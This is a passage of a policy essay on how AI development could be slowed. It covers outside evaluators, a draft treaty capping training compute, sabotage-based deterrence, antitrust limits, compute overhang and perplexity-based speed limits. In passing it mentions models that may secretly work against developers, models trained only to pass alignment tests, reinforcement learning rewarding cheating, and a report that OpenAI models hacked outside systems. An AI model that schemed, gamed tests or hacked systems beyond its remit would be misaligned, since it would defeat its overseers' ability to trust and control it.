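In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges is right about authority, and a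 law that made evaluators compulsory would do much to fix that. The criticism is less persuasive as a description of what METR has done, since a captured evaluator is unlikely to have published the figure of 1.97.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor needs a definite claim to check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence itself should be public. Her objection matters less for verifying pacing than for verifying safety, because an evaluator can confirm that a company waited 90 days without knowing whether its model is safe.

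OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

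All of this concerns American companies that volunteered. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a Californian nonprofit's report on Anthropic, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese evaluator's report on Moonshot. An international version would need inspectors whom both governments approved, and each government would worry that the inspectors were stealing its secrets.

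### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It is a ban in the sense used here, although the institute intends it to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors AI chips and limits both training and research.

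The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must declare the run and let inspectors monitor it.
- Further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³.

Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ceiling is roughly a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4.

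Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to be exempt would be too slow to break that limit in a reasonable time. It could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in 18 days, so smaller runs would often go unnoticed.

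The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could demand inspections of suspicious sites. They could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a country that persisted, whether or not it had signed.

The institute acknowledges many of the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and some governments might abuse the powers the agreement gave them. The institute accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence much more dangerous, but anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent will find such sacrifices absurd.

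The ban on research is probably the hardest part to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce this ban, governments would have to watch scientists, question them and decide which papers they may write. A democracy could do this for a narrow subject, as governments do for the design of nuclear weapons, but AI research is spread across thousands of universities and companies. But without the ban, better methods could gradually make the limits on computing useless.

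Enforcing an agreement is no easier. Bombing a data center in a small country might stop a dangerous project, but bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The threat of bombing would therefore be least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence, so the agreement depends on both wanting to keep it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, assumes that rival states won't trust each other. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The threatened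 state would therefore try to wreck the project before it succeeded, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to begin.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects. A state could start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs by cyberattack. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or the data center. They think this standoff already exists in rough form, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond, build data centers away from cities and allow some inspection. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and have the United States make more of its own chips.

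Deterrence requires no signed agreement. It also would not restrict ordinary AI, so patients and customers would lose much less than under the draft treaty. But it would not slow development until a state believed that its rival was close to a decisive advantage. Until then, researchers would have no more time for safety than they have now.

It also requires each side to recognize the danger point. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could estimate the acceleration only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether a rival was about to reach full recursive self-improvement. Attacking too early might start a war over an ordinary product, while waiting for certainty might let the project succeed first.

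Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, but the threat of sabotage deters a rival only if its AI project is vulnerable. Each side therefore has a reason to weaken this deterrence by burying its data centers, improving its security and keeping copies of its model weights elsewhere. Even protecting models from thieves, which nearly everyone wants AI companies to do, makes them harder for a rival to disable.

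The two proposals overlap. The draft treaty would eventually allow members to sabotage a violator's AI work, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to do even without a treaty, and deterrence works better with the inspections a treaty would provide. The treaty's advantage is that it gives states other steps to take before sabotage. Slowing AI now, and not just stopping the final step, requires some version of that agreement, though probably with much higher limits than the institute proposes.

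### Antitrust law

American companies could slow down together without a treaty, but they may need a change in the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, a prosecutor could call that a deal to limit output. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

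Good intentions are a poor defense against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that the engineers couldn't overrule it by claiming that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

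Antitrust regulators have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to develop a technology more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution, a delay that meant dirtier air for the public. The carmakers settled the case without a trial. A pact among leading AI companies could likewise protect their profits, especially if it made it harder for newcomers to compete.

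Companies can do a lot without breaking the law. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, and they can jointly ask Congress to restrain them all. They can share safety research, though they should be careful about exchanging release dates. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. But the Sherman Act covers promises that take effect once a named group of rivals has signed them, even though such a promise might otherwise break the deadlock between the companies.

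Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements that a regulator has approved and can cancel. Or it could set the pace itself, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement. The second option is better in that elected lawmakers would decide how much competition to give up, but it depends on a president who has so far rejected the idea of slowing down.

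## The objection that a slowdown would not work

A slowdown could fail even if the leading developers and their governments sincerely agreed to it. AI might improve suddenly when the limit ended, or better methods might get round the limit while it lasted. It might be impossible to tell how fast AI was improving, and companies that had only promised to slow down might change their minds.

### A jump when the limit ends

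An *overhang* is unused potential that builds up while a restriction is in place. If a rule stops companies from training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, a company could use all those chips and ideas at once when the rule ends.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this objection in the discussion of Grace's 2022 essay. He argued that slowing AI creates overhangs in both computing power and methods, which would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. He compared this to an old joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. On this view, the danger depends partly on how much hardware is available when a dangerous system arrives, since more hardware lets it run faster and in more copies.

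Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows 4.5 times a year, and governments freeze it for two years while chip production continues as before. When the freeze ends, a company could train a model with 20 times the compute of the last one. Without the freeze, companies would have reached that size at about the same date, but they would have built several models on the way and had the chance to find their faults.

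Grace includes a version of this argument among the reasons for going fast. It holds that smooth progress makes it harder for one developer to shoot ahead, and that people are less likely to trust a system that turns out to be much stronger than they expected. She finds such arguments plausible but thinks they could go either way, and she knows of no decisive analysis. She also distrusts clever arguments for doing something that looks dangerous. She thinks that the less thought people have given to a question, the more they should favor actions that are good on most assumptions, such as slowing a dangerous technology. Finally, she complains that safety researchers treat the enormous difficulty of alignment as a reason to work harder, but any difficulty in slowing AI as a reason to give up.

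These points don't refute Shah, but governments could design a limit that avoids most of the jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress follows a limit on training compute only if the limit either ends suddenly or is evaded, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Governments could prevent a sudden end by lifting the limit in steps. If they let the largest training run double every three months, companies would need about 13 months to use up the 20-fold backlog, and researchers could study each new model along the way.

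Catching up may also be harder than the example assumes. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that progress leads to more progress. Investors pay for the next data center partly because the last model sold well, so they might fund fewer chips if they expected a long limit. That reply was stronger a few years ago. Companies now use most of their chips for things other than training frontier models, and they would keep buying chips to serve customers during a freeze. When the freeze ended, they could switch those chips to training.

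The essay also objects that the argument gives more weight to a side effect of slowing than to its main effect, which is delay. Side effects sometimes outweigh main effects, but anyone who claims this should have to show it. The worry about side effects applies most to a hard stop with a fixed end date, because chips would pile up and everyone would know when they could use them.

### Better methods under a limit on compute

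Algorithms can keep improving even if compute is limited. Researchers measure the two together as *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If a company has four times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is 12 times as large.

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Suppose some dangerous capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and methods kept improving at that rate, developers would reach it in 2.7 years. If governments froze compute at today's level, developers would take 6.3 years through better methods alone, so the freeze would delay the capability by 3.6 years.

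These estimates come from before the acceleration of 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so methods are probably improving faster than threefold. If they improve at twice the earlier pace, the yearly gain is ninefold, and at three times the pace it is 27-fold:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Time without a freeze | Time with compute frozen | Delay |
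|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 27 times | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 8 months |

In general, a freeze delays a capability by *T* × ln *g* / ln *a*, where *T* is the time it would have taken without the freeze, *g* is the yearly growth in compute and *a* is the yearly gain from better methods. The faster methods improve, the shorter the delay. A freeze is still useful in the middle row of the table, where the delay is over a year, about as long as Amodei hopes for.

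The table assumes that methods improve just as fast with compute frozen. They probably wouldn't if the freeze covered experiments as well as the largest training runs, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI systems that do research need it to run. If a freeze cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, the delay would be 4.4 years instead of 1.3. A freeze that covered only the largest runs might instead speed up progress on methods, since companies could use the spare chips to research them. The main factual question about any such limit is therefore how much progress on methods depends on compute.

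Under a fixed limit, more developers can also reach a given capability each year. If a capability takes 100,000 chips today and methods improve threefold a year, it will take about 3,700 chips in three years. If they improve ninefold a year, it will take about 140. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so the number of chips needed may fall more slowly, but a government would still have to keep lowering its limit and watching smaller sites. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research too.

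Laws can also limit the wrong kind of compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that AI advances through ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length when they answer. Caputo also saw signs that progress in pretraining was stalling, but OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than before. The warning about the rules has held up better, because a limit on pretraining compute doesn't restrict what a developer does with the model afterward.

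### Measuring the pace with perplexity

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a speed limit must be based on another measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

Suppose a model reads two words of a new text. Before each word, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. It gives the actual first word a probability of 1/2 and the actual second word 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability the model gave to the right word. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity,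 called *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Real models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

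Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says most of modern AI harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so he considers better prediction the key to progress in AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

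Unlike a limit on compute, this yardstick accounts for better methods, because a more efficient developer reaches a lower loss with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason.

The published figures have already proved useful for tracking the pace of AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Anyone who had planned a slowdown around the old rate would have badly underestimated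 the pace.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss is fixed before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and teaches it to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 as equals, because their losses are almost the same, at about 0.904. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, and o1 scores 142.5.

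Kaplan fears that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is reasonable, because training that rewards results can also reward a model for cheating to get them. He also considers the measure easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look *high*. If the test used code, the developer could leave much of its best code out of pretraining and add it later.

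Companies can't compare their scores directly, either, because each uses its own test text and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models have lower perplexity per token and would appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. For example, if a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 if the word is one token, but 0.6 if it is two.

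The comparison problem is fairly easy to solve. Developers could report loss per character, and outside evaluators could test every model on the same secret documents. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, because it concerns capability that perplexity cannot measure. Pachocki allows for "other measurements", and a sensible limit would need several, including tests of finished models. Perplexity could then serve as an early warning that a much stronger model is coming.

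Some slowdowns would not need a precise measure of capability. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply after a company trained a significantly more capable model. Evaluators would have to judge what counts as significant, but a small error would matter little. Under a strict ceiling, a company that misjudged its position might cross the limit by accident.

### The White House accord

Even a well-measured limit is useless if companies ignore it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei, Musk and Huang signed, along with Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company that trains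 and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

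Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the summit followed suggestions from technology leaders to slow frontier AI or risk losing control of it. Yet none of the four commitments limits how fast a company can do its research. The accord could slow a company indirectly if the company's board halted work until a serious problem was fixed, but the company would decide which problems were serious enough.

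The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the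 company's models began hacking outside systems.

Voluntary promises also bind only the people who make them. Shah's other objection to slowing AI was that it would probably slow developers who care about safety the most. A company that says its tools are useful and could never be dangerous has no reason to make such a promise. A law covering every sufficiently capable model would avoid this problem.

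The US government has already shown that it can compel an AI company to act. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) describes a reported 30-day review, during which even the developer's own employees would have limited access to a model. If those reports are accurate, the framework could slow AI more than the accord, because it would interrupt a company's use of its newest model in research, although both are voluntary.

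### Who should set the pace

The critics of voluntary promises include people who want much stricter control of AI. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. He also believes that Amodei is sincere. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies should not pace themselves, for roughly these reasons:

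- Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has not been worried enough to delay the sale, so his commercial ambitions evidently come first.
- Each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt tests that it already carries out. Anthropic could also revise any proposal that got in its way.
- Outside evaluators have little power unless the government backs them with the threat of large fines, as it does for bank supervisors.
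- Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, while those who earn as much will depend on the same people who fund the company.

Karpf compares the likely result to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its accounting fraud. He would rather the government use the powers it already has, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive.

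Amodei has since answered part of Karpf's criticism. Karpf was writing about the September essay, and in November Amodei outlined legislation that would make evaluators compulsory, which is hard to describe as self-regulation. Karpf's argument about pay still applies, because a law can require evaluators without making them independent. One solution is to charge every AI company a fee and let a public agency hire the evaluators. The American agency that supervises national banks already raises its budget by charging those banks fees.

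*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938 to 1978, is a classic example. In those forty years it let no new airline join the major carriers on their main routes, so the established airlines faced less competition and passengers paid more. AI rules could likewise protect the largest companies if only they could afford to comply. *Fortune* reports that developers of open-weight models worried that the government's unpublished framework might lead customers to prefer closed models that Washington appeared to have approved.

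Andreessen describes the supporters of AI regulation as "Baptists" and "bootleggers", labels from the politics of Prohibition. The Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers supported the ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally. He casts the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups.

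But a warning can be both self-interested and true. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont, after resisting controls for years, announced that it would stop making CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes, but independent scientists had shown that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Likewise, people do not have to trust Amodei to believe that AI is becoming harder to monitor, because the British government has tested this. Opponents of slowing down have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Huang ran the company that sells them chips.

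Motives matter more in judging a particular rule. A rule that requires expensive paperwork from every developer would help the leading companies, and the public should suspect any of them that proposes it. A compulsory wait before a company can use its best new model in research would mainly burden the leading companies. Karpf's suspicion is therefore a good reason to check whom each of Amodei's proposals would burden, but not to reject slowing altogether.

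### Technologies that people have slowed before

Skeptics sometimes claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Three cases from the past half century suggest otherwise, though none is very close to AI:

| | Recombinant DNA | Human reproductive cloning | Nuclear power in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restrained it | Biologists, then the agency that funded them | Governments, with strong public support | Regulators, courts, local opponents and rising costs |
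| How long | A seven-month pause, then rules that loosened over several years | Since 1997 | Very few new reactors since the 1970s |
| What it cost | Some delayed research | Very little | More air pollution from coal |
| Main likeness to AI | Researchers raised the alarm themselves | Scientists in many countries could attempt it | A few large companies at conspicuous sites |
| Main difference from AI | Little money was at stake | Few people wanted it | Other fuels could replace it |

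In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The riskiest permitted experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its funding, and it relaxed them as evidence of safety grew.

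This is the best precedent for Carlsmith's restraint in stages. The biologists paused briefly, used the time to decide on safeguards, and had a way to loosen them. But they were a small group who mostly depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Once companies began competing, the rules influenced who won. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. A rival team working with the new company Genentech had built the human insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining AI models would similarly favor whoever was best at reinforcement learning.

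Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries later made it a crime. Congress never did. Still, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human being, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The case shows that restraint can last for decades without a worldwide police force. It is weak evidence about AI, however, because human cloning offers no military advantage, would endanger the child, and would appeal to very few customers.

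Nuclear power is a better test, because it was valuable and had a powerful industry behind it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. American power companies canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about thirty years. Stricter safety rules and lawsuits made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. High interest rates and weaker demand for electricity also contributed to the decline.

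The slowdown in nuclear power probably did a lot of harm. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. By the same reasoning, some people died because utilities burned coal instead of building reactors. This supports Andreessen's concern about the harm caution can do. Nobody had planned the slowdown or decided when it should end, and the rules were much easier to tighten than to relax.

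Not every country followed. France went on building reactors and came to rely on them for most of its electricity. If the United States slowed AI in the same way, China could carry on as France did. Still, most reactors built today descend from designs of the 1950s and 1960s. When the country that does much of the inventing slows down, others may keep building without advancing the technology much. The same may be true of AI if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models.

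In all of these cases restraint succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often it fails. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. AI has the kind of military value that tempted the Soviet government, and it has paying customers, which human cloning lacked. A request from respected scientists was enough to pause recombinant DNA research for seven months, but a similar request would probably not hold back AI companies for long without a law behind it.
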